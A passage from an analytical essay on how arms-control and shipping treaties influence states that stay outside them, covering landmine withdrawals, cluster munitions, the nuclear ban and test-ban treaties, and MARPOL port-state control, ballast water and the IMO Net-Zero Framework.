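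Two years later, Biden broke with his own policy by approving a delivery of mines to Ukraine. He approved a second delivery only twelve days after the first, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. American officials said that the mines needed a battery to explode and would become harmless within weeks. But Ukraine is a party to the treaty and had promised never to acquire such weapons. By supplying them, the United States was helping Ukraine breach the treaty, although it had undertaken in 2022 not to encourage breaches.

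Hegseth's memo, published by the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, went further than the 2020 policy in one respect, by ordering the armed forces to stop destroying usable mines. It gave officials 90 days to propose a permanent policy, and its interim rules apply until the secretary signs one. Commanders can authorise the use of mines themselves and need only notify him afterwards.

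The memo still rules out persistent mines, except a few for training in mine clearance. Every mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days, however soldiers lay it, a standard that the memo describes as stricter in some respects than the Amended Mines Protocol. Hegseth also cited that protocol at length and promised to protect civilians. Bower would expect such language from a holdout, but here it accompanies a decision to use mines more freely. The remaining limit is also easy for the United States to meet, because its forces already had mines that destroy themselves.

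### The mines near Shiraz

In late March 2026, during the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, photographs appeared online of mines in a residential area near the southern Iranian city of Shiraz. Four munitions experts identified them as American BLU-91/B antitank mines, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Aircraft scatter these mines with a system called Gator, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have it. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts from public images, located some of the mines near a missile base. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) reports that American forces had already attacked that base.

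The American government has not confirmed any of this. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon thirteen questions, including whether and where it had used the system. Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon had not answered press questions. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), concludes only that American forces "may have used antivehicle mines", and it lists the United States as a possible user.

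Even confirmed use of these mines would not contradict the Mine Ban Treaty. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, points out that the treaty does not cover antitank mines. But Gator can also scatter antipersonnel mines, so Human Rights Watch asked whether the aircraft had dropped both kinds. The experts identified only antitank mines.

*Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (The War Zone, 2026) reports that the last confirmed American use of Gator mines before 2026 was in the 1991 Gulf War, although there are unconfirmed reports of their use in Afghanistan in 2001. The long American pause therefore began six years before the treaty, which could at most have prolonged it.

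### Withdrawals and new production

Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, the first to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states were out by the end of December (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026), and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. All five border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited the "security situation in our region" (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

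Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war remains bound by the treaty until the war ends. In July 2025 its government instead announced that it would suspend the treaty during the war with Russia. Human Rights Watch (2026), in its summary of *Landmine Monitor 2026*, calls such a suspension unlawful and considers Ukraine still fully bound. It reports that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new antipersonnel mines, including types dropped by drones. Russia, which has not joined the treaty, had by then laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the Ukrainian government gave this as its reason. Russia's conduct in the war thus had more influence on Ukraine's behaviour than the treaty had on Russia's.

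Two of the departing states have definite plans to make mines again. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers, starting in 2026, and that Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, which would revive a trade that had almost stopped. Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire mines.

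These plans have lengthened the list of producers. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) listed 12 non-parties that made antipersonnel mines or kept the option of making them, only one more than in 2014. It classed four of them as active producers: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. The 2026 report lists 15 and adds Poland to the active group.

Few governments criticised the withdrawals. By December 2025, at least 22 of the then 166 parties had expressed deep concern, according to Human Rights Watch. Many of the governments that would normally have led the criticism are military allies of the five withdrawing states and share their fear of Russia. The lack of criticism is a serious problem for Bower's mechanism, which works only if someone is willing to impose consequences on a state for its choice.

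Most parties have stayed in the treaty, though. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. The treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, after Lebanon joined during a conflict, and 157 of them report having no stockpile. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines since 1999.

### Cluster munitions and the investors behind them

The Convention on Cluster Munitions borrowed much from the Mine Ban Treaty. Norway started the process after talks among all the major powers had stalled, and 107 governments adopted a complete ban in Dublin in May 2008, without the largest producers. The convention gave campaigners another way to reach companies in non-parties, through their financiers.

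The convention forbids a party to assist anyone in making cluster munitions, and some parties take this to include investing in a company that makes them. Belgium banned such investment in 2007, before the convention existed. Ten other countries later passed laws against it, among them Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and New Zealand. Norway's government pension fund, one of the largest investors in the world, began excluding manufacturers in 2005. American companies have no duties under the convention because their government rejected it, but those that make cluster munitions may still lose investors such as Dutch pension funds.

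Exclusion seldom deprives a large company of capital, because other investors can buy the securities that these funds won't. It works better when the banned product brings in a small part of the company's revenue, because dropping the product is then easier than explaining it to shareholders every year.

Textron, an American maker of aircraft and weapons, seems to fit this description. In August 2016 it announced it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters explosives designed to find and hit vehicles. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Common Dreams (2016), called Textron the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions. Norway's fund had excluded the company since the end of 2008.

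Textron gave investors a different reason. It said that it depended on foreign sales, which needed approval from the administration and Congress, and that the political climate made approval hard to get. That May, the Obama administration had suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia after evidence that the Saudi-led coalition was using them in Yemen. Losing customers therefore explains Textron's decision better than losing investors does. The stigma around the weapon probably contributed to both losses, since members of Congress who opposed the sales could point to a treaty with about 100 parties.

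Wareham hoped that Textron's exit would clear the way for the United States to permanently end production, transfer and use of cluster munitions. A 2008 Pentagon policy required American forces to stop using, from 2019, any cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their explosives unexploded. But in 2017, the year after Textron's exit, the Pentagon postponed this requirement indefinitely.

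Congress had written the same 1 percent limit into law for exports, which gave it more weight than a Pentagon policy, but the president could waive it. Biden did so in July 2023 to send cluster shells to Ukraine, declaring, as the statute required, that a vital national interest was at stake. The United States announced at least seven such transfers by October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

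Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them. Mines Action Canada, a member of the campaign against the weapons, reports that Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. It also reports evidence that the United States plans to resume production. A long government contract gives a manufacturer a steady income, so foreign investors have much less influence over it. They have none over the state arms industries of Russia, North Korea or Myanmar.

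*Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* nevertheless shows a sharp difference between parties and non-parties. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the report (2026), there has been no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party since governments adopted the convention in 2008. The table compares the report's findings for mid-2025 to mid-2026 with those of *Landmine Monitor 2026*.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
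|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| Confirmed recent use by parties | Ukraine | None |
| Recent use by non-parties | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia; possibly the United States | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Non-parties that produce or keep the option | 15 | 18 |
| Withdrawals so far | 5 | 1 |

There are also allegations that Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, and that Israel, the United States or both used them in Iran in 2026. A researcher for the Monitor told The National that the Monitor could not independently verify these claims (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

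The cluster munition ban has a cleaner record partly because of which states joined it. Ukraine has used both landmines and cluster munitions against Russia, but only its landmine use counts as a treaty breach, because it belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty and not to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The states most likely to fight a large land war mostly stayed out of the cluster munition ban, so its parties' compliance record looks better than the convention alone could have made it.

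Lithuania is the only country to have left the cluster munition ban. Its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, a few months before it gave notice that it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Forty-seven countries condemned the cluster munition withdrawal, a stronger response than the mine withdrawals drew, perhaps because Lithuania acted alone. The condemnation did not persuade Lithuania to rejoin or deter it and four neighbours from leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

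### Did the norm change what states wanted?

The restraint of non-parties up to 2014 has two plausible explanations. Bower's is that the norm changed what governments wanted, or at least what they could do in public without serious consequences. The other is that states gave up weapons they did not need at the time.

Plenty of evidence supported the second explanation even before 2022. The Congressional Research Service traces the doubts about mines to the end of the Cold War, when large land battles seemed unlikely and mines were killing civilians and UN peacekeepers. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines in the Gulf War of 1991. When the investigative arm of Congress reviewed their use in 2002, the Pentagon could offer no evidence that they had harmed the enemy. The United States also kept its exception for Korea, the one place where its plans relied on minefields. Finland and Poland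 both joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, when few people in either country expected a Russian attack. Each destroyed about a million mines, which both countries are now replacing.

The war in Ukraine provides the missing test of the norm, because it made restraint more dangerous. The war greatly increased *G*, the gain from staying outside the ban, for every country that feared a Russian invasion. It also lowered *L*, the loss from staying outside, since a government that left with four neighbours and the sympathy of its allies risked little damage to its reputation. Five of those countries left, and Ukraine broke the treaty while still a member. If the norm had changed what these governments wanted, it should have held up better.

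Bower's explanation still accounts for some of what has happened since 2022. Norway also borders Russia and has kept its commitment, though that border is short and remote. The five departing states gave notice and waited six months before they were free to acquire mines, which suggests they took the legal duty seriously. The United States still rules out persistent mines, which do most of the lasting harm to civilians, although it has dropped almost every other limit it once accepted.

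The norm probably made mines harder to justify using, enough to influence governments with little reason to use them. It also contributed to Obama's and Biden's decisions to adopt limits that the Pentagon had long resisted, but no statute protected those limits when the president changed. There is less evidence that the norm influenced Russia. Russia limited its exports of mines and joined the Amended Mines Protocol, then used antipersonnel mines in Ukraine on a scale that no other country has approached in decades.

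## Nuclear weapons: a ban that no producer joined and a test ban that most observe

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), which outlaws the weapons entirely. Only Britain and France are ratified members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), which outlaws nuclear explosions. The test ban has never taken effect, yet since 1998 only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion.

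The ban treaty would require nuclear-armed states to disarm, and it has hardly changed their conduct. The test ban requires much less of them, and other states can largely verify their compliance.

### What the ban treaty requires

The ban treaty's supporters followed the example of the landmine and cluster munition bans. They wrote a strict text without the main producers and hoped it would stigmatise nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in this effort.

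Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) may not develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. They also may not let another country station them on their territory. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, after fifty ratifications, and did not require any of them to come from a nuclear-armed state.

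A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join the treaty, or join first and destroy them on an agreed schedule. In 2022 the parties set a limit of ten years for states that join first to destroy their weapons, and of 90 days for states hosting another country's weapons to have them removed. The treaty text, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the parties to designate an international authority to verify disarmament. In late 2026 they were still discussing how verification would work.

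By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 signatories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). Joining required little new of most of them, because they had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. South Africa and Kazakhstan had given up the weapons on their territory in the 1990s, long before the ban.

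### The nuclear-armed states' response

On the day governments adopted the ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". In October 2018 Russia and China joined them in a statement that also denied that the treaty could contribute to customary international law. Because every state that makes the weapon objects, the ban is unlikely to bind them as customary law.

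The United States also tried to stop the treaty from taking effect. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of the fifty it needed, the Trump administration wrote to governments that had joined, telling them they had made a strategic error and urging them to withdraw. None did, and the fiftieth ratification came within days.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the ban treaty's first review conference, in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations offering help, but postponed a decision on a trust fund to pay for that help.

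ICAN's Melissa Parke argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. The Los Angeles Times reported that Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and that France had just expanded compensation for people harmed by its tests. The timing suggests a link, but British veterans had campaigned for decades and France's compensation law dated from 2010. Neither measure affects either country's arsenal.

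There are slight signs of the same influence on the NPT, which the five oldest nuclear powers belong to. According to the Inter Press Service, the draft outcome of its 2026 review conference mentioned the human and environmental harm of nuclear testing for the first time, though it contained little about the ban treaty or the test ban. Governments never adopted the draft because the conference ended in May without agreement (UN News, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026).

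Nuclear weapons have become fewer but more modern. The world had just under 15,000 warheads in 2017 and still has more than 12,000, a total the president of the UN General Assembly expects to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Most of the decline comes from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

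ICAN estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states together spent about $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024, roughly 11 percent more than in 2023. Yusupov (2026) notes in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that spending has continued to rise since.

### Allies under nuclear protection

The ban treaty had a better chance of influencing countries that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. Such a country could join without giving up an arsenal, though it would have to stop supporting its ally's threats to use its weapons. No NATO member has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia.

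Some allies briefly took part in the discussion. Norway and Germany attended the 2022 and 2023 meetings as observers, who may speak but not vote. Norway said in 2023 that attending was not a step towards joining. Both countries stayed away in 2025 and 2026.

Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, defended Norway's absence from the 2025 UN nuclear ban talks by citing the threat from Russia and the need for NATO unity, according to *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026). He also argued that NATO needs a credible nuclear deterrent as long as Russia has nuclear weapons. But he supports the test ban, which Norway can observe without weakening the alliance. The German Foreign Office said Russia's war had shown that nuclear deterrence is indispensable, according to Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil*.

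Japan has never sent an observer to the ban treaty's meetings, although it is the only country to have been attacked with nuclear weapons in war. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said in November 2026 that attending "would send the wrong message", as quoted in Jiji Press' *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, is reportedly open to reviewing Japan's 1967 principle against allowing nuclear weapons onto its territory, according to UA.News' *Japan declines observer role at UN nuclear conference*.

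### Public opinion in Japan and the United States

The Japanese government holds this position against the wishes of most voters. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan and found that about 75 percent wanted the country to join the ban treaty, 17.7 percent were opposed, and 7.3 percent were undecided. In an experiment within the survey, neither policy arguments against joining nor social pressure turned respondents' opinion against the treaty.

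The same researchers found American opinion easier to change. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a national survey experiment with 1,219 people. Some respondents received the US government's criticisms of the treaty, while others received cues about what different groups thought of it. Both kinds of message could increase opposition to the treaty, but the government's arguments were the most effective, especially that the treaty would harm security or was badly designed as an institution. None of the messages did much to change people's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. Many Americans apparently want a world without nuclear weapons but can be persuaded that this treaty is the wrong way to get there.

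Daarstad, Park and Balogh reanalysed the American data and found no coding errors that would change the conclusions. The results also held when they measured party loyalty differently. Women's support for the treaty responded more to the security arguments, and men's to the institutional ones.

Baron and colleagues concluded that Japan's government would not be able to "hide from the Treaty". Six years later it still would not send an observer. Another poll, in 2021, helps explain why. *Grappling with the TPNW*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, reported that 71 percent of the Japanese public favoured joining but only 28 percent of members of parliament did. Supporting the treaty in a survey requires nothing further of a respondent, and few Japanese voters choose a party on this issue. Broad public support gives a treaty little influence when no voters or exporters will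 punish a government for staying out.

### Banks and pension funds

Campaigners have also tried to influence the companies that make nuclear weapons through their investors, as they did with cluster munitions. By 2024, ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX had counted 109 financial institutions with policies against investing in such companies, though many of the policies had gaps. In January 2018, six months after governments adopted the ban treaty, the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons makers. Norway's government fund had begun excluding them more than a decade before the treaty.

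In a 2025 report, ICAN and PAX still found 260 financial institutions with substantial investments in 24 companies involved in making nuclear weapons. The institutions held about $514 billion in the companies' shares and bonds. That sum covers everything the companies do, including civilian aircraft, so the amount that funds nuclear weapons is much smaller.

Nuclear weapons are also a much more secure source of revenue than the cluster munitions that Textron stopped making. Northrop Grumman, for example, is building the US government's next land-based missile, the Sentinel. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that the programme would cost about $141 billion. Several European investors have relaxed their rules on investing in arms companies since Russia invaded Ukraine.

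### Why the test ban is not in force

The test ban prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. By its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because its minimum participation clause requires all 44 states it lists to ratify. These states took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor at the time. Britain, Russia and China wanted this condition so that they would not be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly.

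Nine of the 44 are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

| State | Position on the test ban | Last known nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | September 1992 |
| China | Signed, not ratified | July 1996 |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | October 1990, as the Soviet Union |
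| India | Never signed | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never signed | May 1998 |
| North Korea | Never signed | September 2017 |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | None confirmed |
| Egypt and Iran | Signed, not ratified | None |

Each of the 44 has a veto, so North Korea could keep the treaty from taking effect even if the other eight ratified.

President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the test ban treaty, but the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Ratification needed 67 votes in favour. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. No president has asked the Senate to vote on the treaty again. Many analysts expect China not to ratify until the United States does.

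### The halt in testing

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests after 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, The Korea Times reports. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The United States, Russia and China have observed the central rule of the test ban treaty, although it is not in force and none of them currently has a ratification in place.

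The two largest testing programmes stopped before the test-ban treaty was concluded in 1996. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when Congress passed a law restricting tests. The end of the Cold War and each other's example explain why they stopped. The treaty's influence is more visible in China, which kept testing until the final weeks of the negotiations and announced a moratorium in July 1996, as the text neared completion. France finished its last series of tests that January, after protests around the world, and ratified the treaty in 1998.

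India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, partly because another test would put its access to foreign nuclear supplies at risk. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most trade in reactor fuel and equipment, let India buy from them although it had not joined the NPT. India had repeated its promise not to test just before the decision.

### Why states keep observing it

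A nuclear explosion is hard to hide. In 1996 the treaty's signatories set up an organisation to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. The organisation has since built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, including some stations in Russia and China. The network measures vibrations in the ground, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In 2006, while still unfinished, it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield equivalent to less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

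Very small tests are harder to detect, particularly inside a large underground cavity. The space around the device weakens the vibrations that reach the rock, in theory by a factor of up to 70, so a 1,000-tonne explosion might look like one of about 14 tonnes. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force.

The United States accuses China of testing nuclear weapons in secret, which China denies. To improve detection, the US nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connects the experiment with the accusations.

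Advanced nuclear states also have little need to test. The United States spends billions of dollars a year examining old warheads, simulating explosions on supercomputers and running experiments with plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. Its weapons laboratories see no technical or military reason to resume explosive testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar*. The program was only a few years old when the Senate debated the test ban in 1999, and it now addresses one of the Senate's main objections.

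The other reason to hold back is that rivals may test in response. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from a new round. Specialists interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, expected other countries to follow an American test and use it to catch up. The United States would therefore gain little by breaking the halt and would probably lose a lot. The balance is different for a newcomer such as North Korea, which had no earlier tests to rely on and was already under heavy sanctions.

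### Threats to resume testing

Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023. It said it wanted to match the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would test only if the United States did. Russia remains a signatory, so like the United States and China, it still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

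On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, so some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the tests would involve "noncritical" explosions, which do not set off a nuclear chain reaction. *One Year In*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, still describes the president's intentions as unclear.

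Russia responded within a week, when Putin told officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations. Neither country is known to have conducted a nuclear explosion since. This restraint may depend more on what each government expects the others to do than on the treaty. Those expectations can change quickly, and one confirmed test by a major power would remove most of the others' reason not to test.

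### Does stigma need more time?

The nuclear-armed states have mostly observed the test ban, which required little of them and which others could verify, but have ignored the ban treaty, which would have disarmed them. The ban treaty's supporters reply that a stigma takes decades to develop, so it is too early to call the treaty a failure. Knox (2022), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wrote that the treaty had defined nuclear weapons as illegitimate under international law for the first time. On this view, that definition will gradually change what soldiers, investors and voters accept.

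Chemical weapons provide some support for this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, and the United States signed it that year but did not ratify it until 1975. In 1993 governments agreed to destroy their stocks under international inspection. But the United States and the Soviet Union helped write the 1993 treaty, and both had come to see chemical weapons as much less useful than their nuclear arsenals, so the stigma helped them give up weapons they no longer needed.

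If the ban treaty is working in the same way, its influence should appear first among allies such as Norway, Germany and Japan, which would have much less to give up than the nuclear powers. Since 2022 these governments have become more attached to nuclear deterrence. Supporters of the treaty can attribute this to Russia's war and expect it to be temporary, but a stigma that weakens whenever countries feel threatened would do little to make them give up a weapon they keep for those times.

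## Shipping rules: binding the ships of non-parties, and opposition from a holdout

Unlike nuclear weapons, which a country can keep at home, cargo ships have to visit foreign ports to earn money. Countries that join shipping treaties use this to apply the rules to ships from countries that never joined. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees most of these treaties.

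Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and whose law governs it at sea. Owners can choose almost any flag, and many choose Panama or Liberia without living or trading there. If a treaty covered only its parties' ships, owners could escape it by registering elsewhere. Such leakage would be unusually easy because owners can change a ship's flag through paperwork, without the years it takes to move a factory.

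The United States did not join a 2004 treaty on ballast water but put the treaty's limits into its own regulations. In contrast, since 2025 it has led the opposition that has kept the IMO from adopting a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions.

### The no-more-favourable-treatment clause

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, dates from 1973 and took effect in 1983. Its six annexes limit pollution by oil, chemicals, packaged goods, sewage, garbage and exhaust gases.

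Article 3 applies the convention to ships that fly a party's flag or operate under a party's authority. Under Article 5(4), reprinted in the Nigerian National Assembly's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (2007), parties must also apply the convention's requirements to ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that "no more favourable treatment is given to such Ships". According to Lo Piccolo's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, a guide from the Bahamas ship registry, the aim is to protect ships of ratifying countries from a competitive disadvantage.

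Suppose a freighter from a country outside MARPOL arrives in Rotterdam.

1. An inspector boards and asks for its MARPOL certificates. The ship has none, because its flag state is not a party, though it may carry similar papers from a private surveying company.
2. A ship with valid certificates would normally pass at this stage. Without them, the inspector looks more closely, for instance at the equipment that removes oil from waste water before the crew pumps it overboard.
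3. If the equipment is inadequate, the port authorities must stop the ship from sailing until it no longer poses an unreasonable threat to the sea. They may let it go to the nearest suitable repair yard.
4. They inform the flag state's consul or the authority that registered the ship. If they have delayed the ship unduly, the owner can claim compensation.

The IMO revised its inspection procedures in 2025 but still divides inspections into initial and more detailed ones, according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026). The procedures are not mandatory, but regional groups of port authorities widely follow them (MaritimeCyprus' *Revised Port State Control (PSC) Procedures* (2026)).

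The freighter's government has never accepted a duty. But the owner pays for the repairs and loses income while the ship is idle, so the owner has a good reason to fix the equipment before the ship leaves home.

The clause also gives flag states less reason to stay out, because the shipowners who register with them have to comply anyway. By June 2021 the parties to MARPOL's oil annex had registered 99 percent of the world's tonnage. Only 100 states had joined the annex on air pollution, but they accounted for 97 percent. The clause was probably one of several causes of this wide participation. A flag state that joins can also issue certificates that other parties must accept, which spares its shipowners longer inspections.

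### Why port control is lawful

A port is part of a state's territory, and a ship that voluntarily enters it submits to that state's law. The legal scholar Ringbom (2023) explains in *Vessel-Source Pollution* that international law gives ships no general right to enter foreign ports, so a government can set conditions for entry. These conditions are compatible with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, which protects non-parties from new obligations, because the conditions apply to the ship, not its government.

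A port state may set rules for visiting ships, but it may not discriminate or abuse its rights, and its penalties should be proportionate. Ringbom considers the legal basis strongest for rules on fixed features of a ship. A tanker without a required double hull is in breach while it is in port, wherever it has been. Rules on what a ship did far out at sea are harder to justify. The United States acted on its own as a port state in 1990, when it required double hulls after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

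Port control also misses ships that never call at a port. The Paris MoU (2026), through which European countries and Canada coordinate inspections, warns that ships operating outside legitimate oversight pass through its members' coastal waters without entering a port.

Governments can also misuse inspections. InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026) includes a complaint by Panama that its ships made up more than half of one month's detentions in the Asia-Pacific region, during a trade dispute unrelated to the ships' condition. If Panama is right, a port state can use inspections to punish a government over other disputes.

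### American ballast water rules

Ships carrying little cargo take on seawater as ballast, then pump it out when they load. The water can carry larvae, algae and bacteria across an ocean. Zebra mussels probably reached North America's Great Lakes this way in the 1980s, and they have clogged water pipes there ever since.

The IMO's 2004 ballast water convention limits the organisms a ship may discharge. The United States has not joined it, but in March 2012 the US Coast Guard issued a rule with almost identical limits.

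| | Ballast water convention | US Coast Guard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms of 50 micrometres or more | Fewer than 10 viable per cubic metre | Fewer than 10 living per cubic metre |
| Organisms of 10 to 50 micrometres | Fewer than 10 viable per millilitre | Fewer than 10 living per millilitre |
| *E. coli* bacteria | Fewer than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres | Same |
| Intestinal enterococci | Fewer than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres | Same |
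| Approval of treatment equipment | By national authorities, under IMO guidelines and, since 2019, a binding code | By the Coast Guard, after tests by independent laboratories |
| Took effect | September 2017 | June 2012 |

The convention limits "viable" organisms, while the American rule limits "living" ones. Ultraviolet light can leave an organism alive but unable to reproduce, so it may be considered harmless under the convention but still count toward the American limit. In 2015 the Coast Guard refused to accept a test that counted only organisms able to reproduce, which several manufacturers had used to win approval elsewhere. The agency did not approve its first treatment system until December 2016, when other governments had already approved more than 60. In the meantime, ships could use some foreign-approved systems for up to five years.

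The pressure for an American rule was domestic. Statutes from 1990 and 1996 already required the government to keep invasive species out of ballast discharges as far as practicable, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Standards for Living Organisms in Ships' Ballast Water Discharged in U.S. Waters* (2012). Ships had been exchanging their ballast water in mid-ocean, but the results varied widely and some ships could not do it on their routes. Several U.S. states were also writing their own limits, and the EPA had begun regulating the same discharges under a separate law.

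The convention mainly influenced the numerical limits the Coast Guard set. In 2009 the Coast Guard proposed starting with the IMO limits and later adopting much stricter ones. It put off the stricter limits after receiving 662 letters, many objecting that it had not analysed the costs. While it was finishing the rule, the EPA's scientific advisers also found that existing tests could not verify anything stricter than the IMO level. Manufacturers had been designing equipment for that level since 2004, so it was also the level that ships could meet.

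The United States would therefore almost certainly have regulated ballast water without the convention, though perhaps later or with different limits. Fear of foreign inspectors does little to explain the Coast Guard's 2012 rule, because the convention was not yet in force. The Coast Guard itself used port control, applying the rule to foreign ships that discharge ballast in American waters.

### How the Net-Zero Framework would work

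Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions by around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved draft rules to reach it, called the Net-Zero Framework. The rules would amend MARPOL's annex on air pollution. They would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

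The fuel standard limits the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy it uses over a year, including emissions from producing the fuel. The draft sets two limits that tighten each year. The easier limit would go from 4 percent below the 2008 average in 2028 to 30 percent below it by 2035, and the stricter one from 17 percent below to 43 percent below.

A ship that misses a limit must buy "remedial units" to cover the difference. In the first years, each tonne of emissions above the easier limit would cost $380, and each tonne between the two limits $100. A ship that beats the stricter limit earns credits that it can save or sell.

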